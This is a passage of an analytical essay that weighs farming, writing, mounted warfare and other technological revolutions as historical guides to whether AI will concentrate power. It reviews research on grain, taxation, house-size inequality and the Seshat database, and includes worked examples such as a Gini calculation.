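# Technological revolutions and the concentration of power: farming, industry, nuclear weapons and information technology as guides to AI

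## What the comparison claims and the terms it uses

A technological revolution is a period in which a new technology, or a group of related ones, changes how a whole society produces goods, fights wars or handles information. The oldest example is farming, which people in several regions took up from roughly 10,000 BCE. Mechanised industry followed in eighteenth-century Britain, nuclear weapons in 1945, and the computer and the internet over the next decades. All four came with changes in who held political and military power. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to predict how AI will affect the distribution of power, and they reach opposite conclusions.

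### Two readings of one history

On one reading, AI will concentrate power because earlier technologies did. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that new technologies can shift the balance of power drastically, as when Britain's early lead in industry helped it build a global empire. A companion profile, *Extreme power concentration*, adds that the printing press moved power from the church towards city merchants, and that factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists and towards industrialising countries. It predicts a larger shift from AI because each of those machines replaced one kind of work, while AI might replace many at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, a world in which a single country, company or person holds almost all power.

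In the printing example, power moved from the clergy to merchants, who may not have been the smaller group. The prediction about AI rests largely on a difference between AI and the older machines, so the history supports only part of the prediction.

The opposite reading is that technologies with many civilian uses spread, and the leader's advantage shrinks. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that if commercial firms drive AI and military algorithms resemble civilian ones, armed forces around the world will adopt the advances quickly. He compared this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, when many countries built up their own industries. He expected gaps in military capability to narrow, both between the United States and China and elsewhere. In *AI and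 the Diffusion of Global Power*, he allows that some applications may strengthen existing powers, but still holds that first movers will gain little in most of them.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) disputes the inference that the gap between countries closes as a technology spreads, using the example of military electrification. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it could not exploit electricity across its forces as Britain did because it lacked the engineers, factories and power supply. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, Russian electricity production per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A country can buy a dynamo much faster than it can train electrical engineers, which may take a generation. Ding and Dafoe's main disagreement with Horowitz is over whether acquiring an invention amounts to being able to use it widely.

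Writers also disagree about how fast the change happens. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, reads the record as showing broad military and political change that came gradually and unevenly, and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. Slow change gives rivals and citizens time to respond, but it doesn't determine who gains from it.

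### General-purpose technologies

Both sides rely on the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer in mind. The third condition matters most. Factory owners saved little energy when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and removed the central shafts and belts.

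The category of general-purpose technologies has no sharp boundary. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define it by six characteristics, among them that the technology has no close substitutes and that it starts out crude. They write that the computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no definite moment of change. The historian Alexander Field has objected that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin can matter enormously, while something as versatile as the felt-tipped pen hardly matters. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply that the pen fails their test because it has many substitutes, and they accept that some historically important inventions fall outside the category.

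Farming, industry and information technology fit, but nuclear weapons do not. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives a list, adapted from earlier work by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, that runs from the domestication of plants (9000 to 8000 BCE) through writing, iron and printing to the steam engine, electricity, the computer and the internet. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) classes nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrow domain, because they permanently changed war and diplomacy but neither they nor nuclear power spread through the economy as electricity did. The same paper ranks farming and industry above the rest, as "production revolutions" that changed the nature of civilisation.

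Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, already shows all three marks of a general-purpose technology. If they are right, nuclear history is a poor guide to how AI will spread through an economy, though it may still show what a government does with a short monopoly on a weapon.

### Power, between states and inside them

Power is the ability of a person, group or state to get the outcomes it wants, including against resistance. Stead and Hobbs use nearly the same wording in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* and credit it to the sociologist Max Weber. The definition covers landlords, generals and software companies.

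Concentration between states means that one or a few states hold a growing share of the world's military or economic power. Concentration inside a state means that its rulers or owners hold a growing share of the power there. The two can move in opposite directions, or one can change while the other stays the same. For example, if fifty governments each acquired a cheap and reliable system for identifying dissidents, none would gain power relative to the others, but the rulers in all fifty countries would gain power relative to their subjects. A claim that some technology "concentrated power" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the concentration was between states or inside them.

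### Three questions to put to every period

Appropriability is how easily an outsider can see, measure and take what someone produces. For example, a tax office can trace a salary paid through a bank much more easily than cash paid for odd jobs. When output is easy to trace, a ruler can take some of it to support officials and soldiers, but bandits can also steal it.

*Do rulers need many people?* Dependence on people is how far rulers and owners need the willing work or military service of many others. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have had to keep a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, and that ordinary people have drawn leverage from their labour and military service. An essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, explains that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could stall. Large projects have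 needed large staffs too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. The military participation ratio, the share of a population that serves in the armed forces, is a rough gauge of how much armies depend on people.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other users, firms and countries after its first use, and lag is the time by which a follower trails the leader. Followers always have the advantage of adopting a technology without having to discover it. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. But as the Russian case shows, a country can have a short lag in a single device and a long lag in the industry that supports it.

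### Orwell on costly and cheap weapons

The best-known attempt to turn such questions into a rule is Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell complained that the press had neglected the most urgent question about the new weapon, which was how hard it is to make. He proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make tend towards despotism, and that a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. A simple weapon, he wrote, "gives claws to the weak" as long as nobody has an answer to it. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

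Orwell's main evidence was the musket and the rifle. Almost any country could produce a musket, and he credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, Orwell thought, every advance in weaponry had helped the state against the individual and the industrial country against the poor one. He counted five states able to wage a major war in 1939 and three in 1945. The atomic bomb seemed to require an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, so he expected it to continue this trend. He thought it would leave two or three super-states that could not conquer each other and whose subjects could not revolt.

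The rule covers both levels of concentration with one variable, the cost of the weapon. But he generalised from examples he picked himself, and he conceded that there would be exceptions. One is on his own list: the longbow armed the subjects of medieval English kings without bringing them anything like democracy. A more serious problem is that an expensive weapon can still depend on many people's cooperation. A Second World War battleship was extremely expensive, but it needed a crew of more than a thousand and was built by shipyard workers who could strike, which made it much less of a tyrant's weapon than its cost alone would suggest.

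### Measures

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (all holdings are equal) to 1 (one holder has everything). It is the average difference between pairs of holdings, divided by twice the mean holding. For example, if five households own 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 hectares, the mean is 4. The differences within the ten possible pairs add up to 40 hectares. Counting each pair in both directions gives 80, and dividing by 25 (five times five, because each household is also paired with itself) gives an average difference of 3.2. The Gini is this average divided by twice the mean, or 3.2 ÷ 8 = 0.4. If one household owned all 20 hectares, the Gini would be 0.8, because the formula cannot reach 1 with so few households. Statisticians often correct for this by multiplying by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of households, which here turns 0.8 into 1 and 0.4 into 0.5. The correction matters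 for a few dozen excavated houses but makes almost no difference for a national census.

The usual measure of the concentration of power between states is a country's share of world output. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Output is only a proxy for power, because a populous farming country can produce a large share of the world's output but need most of it to feed its people, leaving very little for a navy.

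Within a state, the breadth of the franchise, meaning the share of adults with the right to vote, partly indicates who has a formal claim on the government. Its weakness as a measure is that a one-party state can let everybody vote. 80,000 Hours counts over two billion people in electoral democracies and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections, though many of those six billion have the right to vote.

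### What a lead is worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the technology is growing. If leader and follower grow at the same steady rate, the follower today has what the leader had one lag ago, and the ratio between them is

value of a lead = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

A lag that would go unnoticed in steel production can be very large in a technology that doubles every four months. In an economy that grows at 3% a year, and so doubles in about 23 and a half years, a one-year lead puts the leader 3% ahead and a ten-year lead puts it about a third ahead. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lead gives the leader twice as much as the follower, and a twelve-month lead gives it eight times as much.

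The ratio stays constant only while both sides grow at the same rate. Forethought considers a world in which growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, following the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. If one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with no trade or copying between them, the larger is 3 times the size of the smaller once the smaller has grown by a third, and 6 times its size once the smaller has grown by two thirds. The end point of such a process is what Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals completely. Forethought regards copying as the strongest objection to the scenario, and thinks a leader would need to make a concerted effort to prevent copying.

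All of these figures measure quantity, not the chance of victory. A side with eight times as much computing power, or eight times as many drones, is not eight times as likely to win a war. The weaker side may be defending home ground, or may already have enough weapons to do unbearable damage to an attacker.

### Why a handful of cases proves little

Even if all four revolutions had concentrated power, the true chance of a revolution doing so could still be slightly below half, because a process that concentrates power only 47% of the time would do so four times in a row about once in twenty tries. That calculation also treats the cases as independent, but nuclear weapons needed an industrial economy to build them, and the computer needed electricity. The sample shrinks to two if only farming and industry are on the scale that some people expect of AI.

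Garfinkel found this problem in a related claim, that economic growth has been accelerating along one smooth curve since prehistory. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he reviewed several datasets on pre-modern growth, some of them archaeological, and found that a one-off jump around the industrial revolution fits at least as well as a long accelerating trend. The two accounts imply quite different futures, and we cannot tell from the data which is right.

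Survivorship bias distorts the sample further. States that won wars and kept archives are over-represented in the historical record, and so are technologies that turned out to matter. A list of revolutions that shifted power omits inventions that were expected to shift it but did not. Industrial Britain's power also had other causes, including coal, colonies and a strong navy, and historians cannot test what would have happened without them.

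A comparison can be useful even if it is a poor basis for prediction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, notes that scholars in this field openly list the differences between the two. For example, AI is intangible software developed by private firms, while nuclear weapons need physical material and were under state control early on. These scholars still use the comparison to learn what not to do.

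The four revolutions also provide more than four cases to compare, because many countries went through each one under different conditions. Ding and Dafoe use this variation in their study of electricity, which compares Britain with Russia. They also asked whether Russia had trailed in submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology, to separate the effect of its weak electrical industry from whatever else was holding the Russian military back.

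## Farming, writing and the first states, 10,000 to 2000 BCE

Until recently, most scholars explained the first states by surplus. Farming produced more food than foraging, and rulers, priests and soldiers could live on what farmers had left over. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea from Adam Smith through Friedrich Engels and the archaeologist Gordon Childe to Jared Diamond, who in 1997 still treated surplus food as a precondition for centralised government. On this theory, power within a society becomes concentrated because the society has become more productive.

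The dates don't fit well with the idea that farming surpluses caused states to form. People in the Near East were sowing grain by about 9000 BCE, but the first cities with the features of a state, such as Uruk in southern Mesopotamia (now southern Iraq), developed only between 3600 and 3100 BCE. A single state emerged in Egypt around 3000 BCE. If surplus was the cause, it took more than five thousand years to produce a state. No state formed in highland New Guinea, although people in New Guinea began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians. Thousands of years later, the highlanders still lived in small groups that fought each other.

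Mayshar and colleagues add an objection that goes back to Thomas Malthus. In a pre-industrial society, more food usually means more surviving children, so within a few generations the population grows enough to consume the extra food. Hunter-gatherers also became more productive as their techniques improved, but this apparently led to larger populations rather than to kings. Farming spread and improved over several millennia, slowly enough for population to keep pace.

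Some scholars defended the theory by narrowing it. They argued that only intensive farming, with irrigation, fertiliser or crop rotation, could feed a state, and that such farming developed late. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) describes this as a common form of the argument today.

### Circumscription

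The anthropologist Robert Carneiro offered a different explanation in 1970. Farming villages fought each other almost everywhere, he argued, but the consequences of defeat depended on the landscape. In the Amazon forest the losers could move away and clear new land. In a narrow valley on the coast of Peru, between mountains, desert and sea, they had nowhere comparable to go, so they stayed and paid tribute to the winners. Carneiro called this confinement circumscription. Repeated conquest then joined villages into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms into states.

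This theory explains the delay better than surplus does, because farmers could leave a conqueror's reach until the valley filled up. It also relies on what the previous section called dependence on people. A ruler needs farmers, and they have some leverage over him if they can leave. But Carneiro's theory explains little about what the winners took as tribute, which had to be a crop that a ruler could find, carry and store.

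### Why a tax collector prefers wheat

In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argued that cereals made states possible because they are easy to tax. Cereals grow above ground in fixed fields, ripen at a predictable time and store well. Roots and tubers can stay hidden in the soil until the family wants them. "History records no cassava states", he wrote, and he said the same of yam, taro and sweet potato. *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, a popular account by Opie and Atkinson, says Scott thought the original states were in effect protection rackets.

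Mayshar and colleagues, who are economists, turned the idea into a formal theory of appropriability and tested it. The figures below come from the 2019 version of their paper; the *Journal of Political Economy* published a later version in 2022.

They begin with two imaginary societies. The first grows cassava and has plenty of it. Cassava is a perennial root that people can dig up at any time of year, but it rots soon after harvest and, like other roots and tubers, is about 70% water, which makes it heavy for the food it contains. A distant ruler could hardly live on it, however much the farmers had to spare. The second society grows a cereal and starts with no surplus. Its harvest comes in within a short period and has to last the year, so the farmers store the grain, and a collector can take part of it. Some farmers' families then die out or fail to grow. With fewer people on the same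 land, each farmer produces more, so the taxation creates a surplus over what the farmers eat.

Farmers seem to take theft into account when they choose a crop. Mayshar and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where many women, particularly single women, grow bitter and toxic kinds of cassava that take much more work to make edible. Thieves prefer the sweet kind. One woman explained that thieves had emptied her neighbours' whole field overnight.

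In the model, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can tax or loot, and cereals, which both bandits and rulers can take. Without a state, people turn to banditry until bandits gain no more than foragers. A state's elite sets a tax rate, keeps to it, and drives off the bandits at a fixed cost. The state survives only if its taxes cover that cost.

A simplified example shows why the *difference* between crops matters. Suppose a field yields C units of food under cereals and T units under tubers. The farmer will grow cereals only if what remains after tax is at least T, so the most a ruler can take from the field is

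maximum tax = C − T.

If C is 100 and T is 80, the ruler can take up to 20. If better weather adds 50 to both yields, the farmer is far richer, but the ruler's limit is still 20. If T is 95 instead, the limit falls to 5, which may be too little to support any soldiers. In a short summary of their work under the same title, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali call productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty", because regions that had them went without functioning states and stayed poor.

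In the full model, farmers are better off under the elite than among the bandits, even though the elite is selfish. I would not rely much on that result as history, because it depends on rulers keeping their promises about tax. The prediction about where states form is more useful, since it does not require kind or honest rulers.

### Tests with crops, cities and the voyages after 1492

The first test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that places 1,267 pre-industrial societies on a five-step scale, from no authority above the village to a large state. Societies that grew mainly cereals stood about 0.7 of a step higher than the others. But a ruler may have forced farmers to plant cereals, so this doesn't show that the cereals came first. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that influences the choice of crop but that no ruler controls. They used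 the difference between the calories per hectare that cereals and tubers could yield, given only the local climate.

By this method, growing cereals raises a society by 1.17 steps, roughly the distance from a large chiefdom to a state, while land productivity has no significant effect of its own. But the estimate is fairly shaky. Controlling for land productivity lowers it to 0.86 and makes it statistically insignificant, and also allowing for differences between continents brings it back up to 1.06. The two measures are hard to separate because good cereal land is usually good land in general (the correlation is just under 0.8). The method also fails if cereal-friendly climates encourage states in some other way, for example by being healthier. Finally, over 90% of the societies are recorded as they were in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, thousands of years after the first states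 arose.

A better test comes from the exchange of crops between the Old and New Worlds after 1492. Before then, maize was the only main cereal in the Americas, which also had cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes. The Old World had all the other main cereals, but yams were its only major tuber. When ships carried these plants across the Atlantic, cereals gained an advantage over tubers in some regions and lost it in others. Mayshar and colleagues compared each of 151 present-day countries with itself at fifty-year intervals from 1000 to 1950, using an index of government that runs from 0 to 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cereal advantage raised the index by 0.19, or by 0.27 with land productivity held constant. Land productivity again had no significant effect.

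Mayshar and colleagues compare each country with itself over time, so permanent features such as mountains cannot explain the result. Countries that later gained a large cereal advantage were not already diverging from the others before 1500. Conquest is harder to rule out, since European empires spread with the crops and the index measures only whether a territory has a government above the tribal level. Leaving out colonies and protectorates shrinks the effect by about a third. I find the timing more troubling, because most of the effect appears in the sixteenth century, but by their own account farmers in Europe and Africa took up the new crops only in the seventeenth.

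The remaining tests use older evidence. Mayshar and colleagues mapped the wild relatives of domesticated crops to see what early farmers could have domesticated in each place. They divided the world's land into about 17,000 squares. Where wild cereals grew and wild roots and tubers did not, 21% of squares had a city by 400 CE, compared with 1.3% elsewhere. They also compared archaeological sites from before and after farming arrived, and found many more traces of settlement afterward only where farming probably started with cereals. This comparison can show the order of events, which the *Atlas* cannot. But most places where people first domesticated cereals lie in one band of latitude, and in one version of the city test, controlling for latitude halves the effect and makes it statistically insignificant.

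Individual cases partly support the statistics. The sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century and brought more food, more people and larger feasts of pork. According to the surplus theory, chiefs should then have gained power over wider areas, but the highlands stayed as divided as before. In the Congo, the Bushong took up maize and became subjects of a kingdom, while the Lele across the river avoided cereals and stayed independent. However, the Bushong's leader promoted maize, which complicates the example. The Incas freeze-dried potatoes, and Spanish colonists later collected potatoes as tribute, so how easily a crop can be appropriated evidently depends on what people can do with it as well as on the plant itself.

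Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that none of the statistical tests identifies the mechanism linking cereals to hierarchy. Villages might have needed someone to manage a common store, or grain might have encouraged trade or made neighbours worth attacking.

### What house sizes show

Those tests mostly measure layers of government. Archaeologists can also measure wealth by comparing the sizes of houses. For *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (2025), Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues collected the floor areas of 47,019 dwellings at 1,173 sites, covering more than ten thousand years. They calculated a Gini coefficient for each site, corrected for small samples. They also dated each site by how long farming had been common in its region, so they could compare an early farming village in Mexico with one in Mesopotamia.

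| Time since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality barely changed for the first 1,500 years of farming. Kohler and colleagues infer that farming alone could not have raised it, and they identify two conditions that usually accompanied the later rise. One was a hierarchy of settlements, with villages under towns and towns under a capital. The Gini coefficient for houses was about 0.10 higher in the top settlements than in those at the bottom, and it stayed near 0.25 in small independent settlements long after they adopted farming. The other condition was a shortage of land relative to labour. While land was plentiful, a poor household could clear another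 field, but once land was scarce, it had fewer alternatives to working for a richer neighbour. This is much like Carneiro's trap on the scale of a village.

The delay is a problem for the grain theory as well as the surplus theory. Archaeologists have found a large communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BCE. If rulers had needed only a stock of grain, they should have appeared thousands of years before Uruk.

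Regional specialists contributed whatever data they could get, so the sample over-represents Europe, Japan and North America and under-represents most of the tropics. The mix of places also changes from row to row in the table. Britain supplies 157 of the 241 sites in the fourth row, and most of its sites are Roman-era. House size probably understates differences in wealth, and the housing of enslaved people is hard to find. Most importantly for this report, a large house is evidence of wealth and only indirectly of power.

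*Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time* (Feinman, Quequezana and Green, 2025) used nearly the same data to examine how closely inequality followed the size and complexity of a society. The number of levels in the political hierarchy accounted for only 16% of the variation in inequality between sites, or 27% among sites with at least fifty measured houses. Population was also a weak predictor. The largest increase in inequality came after the first cities in Southwest Asia, and centuries after them in Mexico and Central America. The collapse of a state did not always make people more equal. Inequality fell in England after Roman rule ended around 410 CE but rose in central Mexico after the city of Teotihuacan declined around 600 CE.

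Feinman and colleagues conclude that larger societies could become more unequal than smaller ones but did not always do so. They think the outcome depended largely on governance, especially on whether one ruler or many people made the decisions. This is plausible, but the statistical link between centralised rule and inequality is inconsistent. In Kohler and colleagues' analysis, centralised rule was associated with more inequality in Europe and with less inequality worldwide during the first 1,500 years of farming. The direction of cause is also unclear, because rich households may have centralised the government themselves.

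### A family tree of societies

Another weakness of comparing societies is that related ones are not independent cases. If ten peoples inherited both wheat farming and kingship from one ancestor, they are closer to one case than to ten. To account for this, Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures from the *Ethnographic Atlas* on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated how readily societies gained or lost each trait along the branches.

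A society can have grain, a state, both or neither. It can gain or lose one at a time, which gives eight possible changes. If societies form states more readily when they already have grain, the two are linked, and the order of the changes suggests which came first. Higher numbers in this table mean that societies made the change more readily.

| Change | Without the other trait | With the other trait |
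|---|---|---|
| Gaining a state (other trait: intensive farming) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gaining intensive farming (other trait: a state) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Gaining a state (other trait: grain) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Gaining grain (other trait: a state) | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Intensive farming doubled the rate at which states appeared, but states took up intensive farming at six times the rate of other societies and were much less likely to abandon it. Opie and Atkinson conclude that intensive farming was as likely to be a result of states as a cause of them. This undermines the narrowed surplus theory, since rulers may have had the canals dug. Grain, by contrast, generally came before the state, though it was far from enough to produce one. In the raw data, about one in six grain-growing societies was a state, compared with about one in twenty-seven of the rest.

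Fourteen states in the sample did not rely on grain. Ten of them lived mainly on roots or tubers, and most were small states in tropical Africa. Since the estimated rate at which states formed without grain is zero, the model implies that their ancestors had grain and later gave it up, which may be wrong. Among the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states. They suggest that the environment there made grain less rewarding for rulers.

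The link between grain and taxes is central to Scott's argument but has the weakest support. Half of the 38 grain-growing societies with tax records levied regular taxes, compared with 10 of the other 44. In the family-tree analysis, grain again seemed to come before taxes, but the evidence was weaker than for grain and states. Opie and Atkinson score the strength of evidence, treating scores below 2 as weak and above 10 as very strong. Grain and taxes scored 3.38, compared with 22.59 for grain and states. The score for grain and taxes fell to 1.41 when they changed their assumptions about the ancestors of the main language families.

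Researchers can use a language tree to infer a likely order of events, which they cannot do with an ordinary comparison. But they have to assume that societies mostly inherit their institutions along with their language. Many peoples instead copied states and writing from neighbours, and conquerors imposed states on others. Opie and Atkinson reran the analysis assuming that these traits had appeared more recently, and most of the results held.

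### Writing as a tool of administration

A ruler who taxes thousands of households needs a record of who has paid. In Opie and Atkinson's data, 12 of the 30 societies that levied taxes had writing, compared with only 5 of the 53 that levied none. Their model suggests that taxes came before writing. States also formed without writing, though less readily, and states that had writing did not lose it.

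Mesopotamia has the fullest record of how this happened. Officials and traders first counted goods with clay tokens. Later they sealed the tokens inside clay balls, then pressed them into the outside of the balls, and eventually marked flat tablets instead. Around 3300 BCE, scribes in Uruk began to use true writing, which could list people and resources and combine several transactions in one document. Most of the 3,000 to 5,000 earliest texts are administrative. Uruk was already a large city with monumental buildings when writing appeared, so writing cannot have created the state there, and the Inca and Asante states grew large without it.

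Writing may have strengthened states that already existed. In their working paper *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan tracked 32 cities and towns in Mesopotamia and western Iran between 3500 and 2900 BCE. After a place adopted writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings and more images of priest-kings and of officials at work, which the researchers take as signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. Increases in fortifications and metal weapons were associated with the older number tablets, not with writing.

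Benati and colleagues compare each town with its own past, which rules out fixed differences between towns as an explanation, but not a change that brought both writing and big buildings. Rule by religious elites may have been such a change. Writing spread to towns under religious elites, whatever their size or distance from Uruk, but not to towns under clan leaders. Benati and colleagues' explanation is that a clan could rely on personal obligation, while a temple employed unrelated people and needed written records to hold them to their duties. Once they account for who ruled and for other influences on adoption, the effect of writing disappears for every measure except the official scenes on seals. Writing may then have been one of the ways in which temple rule built up the state, but thirty-two places, chosen partly because archaeologists had excavated them well, are too few to be sure.

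At first, writing stayed with the people who already governed. Only the bureaucracy could read, and only trained scribes could write. Merchants and other people outside the elite began to keep their own archives after 2000 BCE, more than a thousand years after the state started using writing. Writing did not require one-man rule, however. Benati and colleagues cite the political scientist David Stasavage's finding that societies with writing were just as likely to govern through councils as societies without it.

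### Power between the first states

Not all of the first states gained lasting power over their neighbours. Uruk's goods and styles spread along the trade routes, and its people founded outposts in the north. Some northern towns shrank in this period, and Hamoukar, an early city in what is now Syria, was left in ruins. But the expansion was brief, and after about 3100 BCE the region broke up again. Most of the north returned to village life during a period of drought. In Egypt, by contrast, fortified city-states fought for several centuries until a single kingdom emerged, which used the Nile to carry grain taxes to its capital. Scott devotes a chapter to the fragility of early states and lists disease, salt in the soil and war among the causes of collapse. Another chapter covers the peoples outside these states who lived partly by raiding and were attracted, as tax collectors were, by full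 granaries.

### Taxable food and closed exits

I think the best explanation combines Scott's argument about grain with Carneiro's about land. Grain gave rulers something to take, and the loss of free land made it harder for farmers to refuse. Northern Mesopotamia fits this well. As its towns grew after 3900 BCE, farmers ran short of land and spread onto more of it, and Benati and colleagues note that harvests then depended mainly on the area a household farmed. An official could therefore estimate the crop by looking at the field. The hills of Southeast Asia were the opposite case. According to Scott's earlier work, states grew up in the rice valleys, while people in the hills stayed free by moving around and planting roots. The combination also explains why people stored grain for thousands of years before anyone used it to support a state.

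Not everyone accepts the argument about grain. *The Origins of States*, an essay on research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, reports that they found crop type did not determine where states arose. Instead, states emerged faster and more often in rich environments that were hard to leave, which is close to Carneiro's view. *Crop cycles and hierarchy*, a preliminary draft by Sestito (2022), still emphasises crops but finds that differences in growing seasons were a basic barrier to centralised states. Taxation might still explain this, since taxes are easier to collect when everyone harvests at once.

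The best cases for settling the dispute would be fertile places that were hard to leave and where people lived on roots. If Schönholzer and François are right, states should have formed there anyway. The small root-growing states of tropical Africa may be examples, but Opie and Atkinson's data do not record whether the people in those states had anywhere else to go.

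## Horses, iron and gunpowder, 1000 BCE to 1700

The first states were small. Akkad in Mesopotamia and the Old Kingdom in Egypt, both from the third millennium BCE, were the earliest to control more than 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Two thousand years later, the largest empires were about thirty times that size. Grain and scarce land may explain why farmers came under rulers, but they don't explain this growth, since people had been growing grain for thousands of years.

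### Seventeen candidate causes

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compares 17 possible causes of complex societies, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, human sacrifice, farm yields and weapons. It uses Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological information on 373 societies from 35 areas in ten parts of the world between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. In each part, the researchers included places where complex societies arose early and places where they arose late, so that the sample would not consist only of famous empires.

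They measured three outcomes. Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in the army, administration and settlements. Specialised government is a count of features such as full-time judges and examinations for officials.

A correlation between weapons and size cannot show which came first, so Turchin and colleagues tried to predict each society's scores from conditions a century earlier. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of causes and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra variable. Models that combined farming with public works, trade and similar services scored 23 to 63 points worse than the best model. By convention, a gap of more than ten points means that a model has essentially no support.

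The best models combined farming with war. The strongest predictor was the joint arrival of iron weapons and cavalry. Farm yields, years since farming began, and the general variety of weapons and armour also improved the predictions. Grain did not, although Opie and Atkinson had linked it to states. The results may be compatible, because Opie and Atkinson asked only whether a society had a state, while Seshat also covers what happened to states for centuries after they formed.

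For scale, the equation is

next century's scale = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10Y + 0.00002L + 0.16W.

S is a society's current scale, where 6 means about a million people and each additional point means ten times as many. Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming became common. W is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for a society with one of them, and 2 for a society with both. The negative S² term slows growth as a society gets bigger, so each society's scale approaches a ceiling.

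Suppose a society harvests one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 3,000 years. Without iron or cavalry, its ceiling is a score of about 4.6, or 36,000 people. With both, the ceiling rises to 6.0, or a million people. If we hold the farming terms fixed, the society's score rises two thirds of the way from the lower ceiling to the higher one in four centuries, which brings it to about 330,000 people. The published coefficients are rounded, so these figures illustrate how the model behaves and do not describe any real country.

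In each major region of Eurasia, very large empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared. The biggest exceeded 3 million square kilometres, and the maximum then stayed near that level for almost two thousand years. Large states took much longer to form after the adoption of farming. The most common gap between adoption and a state of 100,000 square kilometres was about two thousand years, and in 23% of the early farming regions no such state formed before 1500.

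Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback. Turchin and colleagues argue that as mounted warfare spread south, farming societies needed armour, fortifications and cavalry of their own, and small or badly organised ones were more likely to lose. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin et al., 2021) found that military technology advanced with world population, with contact between regions, and with iron and riding, while the size and government of individual states played no major role.

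Orwell's rule that cheap weapons help the weak fits this period badly. Iron arrowheads were cheaper than bronze ones, and stateless peoples could make weapons as easily as empires could, yet the largest states grew. The rule covers rebels and their rulers but omits outside enemies, whose threat can push people into a bigger state.

### Doubts about Seshat

Much of the criticism of Seshat began with a different paper. In 2019 Whitehouse and others used the database to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had reached about a million people. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) found that 61% of the entries on such gods were blank, and that Whitehouse's team had counted every blank as an absence. With the blanks left out, belief in moralising gods appeared before the large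 societies did. Whitehouse's team retracted the paper (Retraction Watch, 2021) but maintains in a corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, that the main findings hold.

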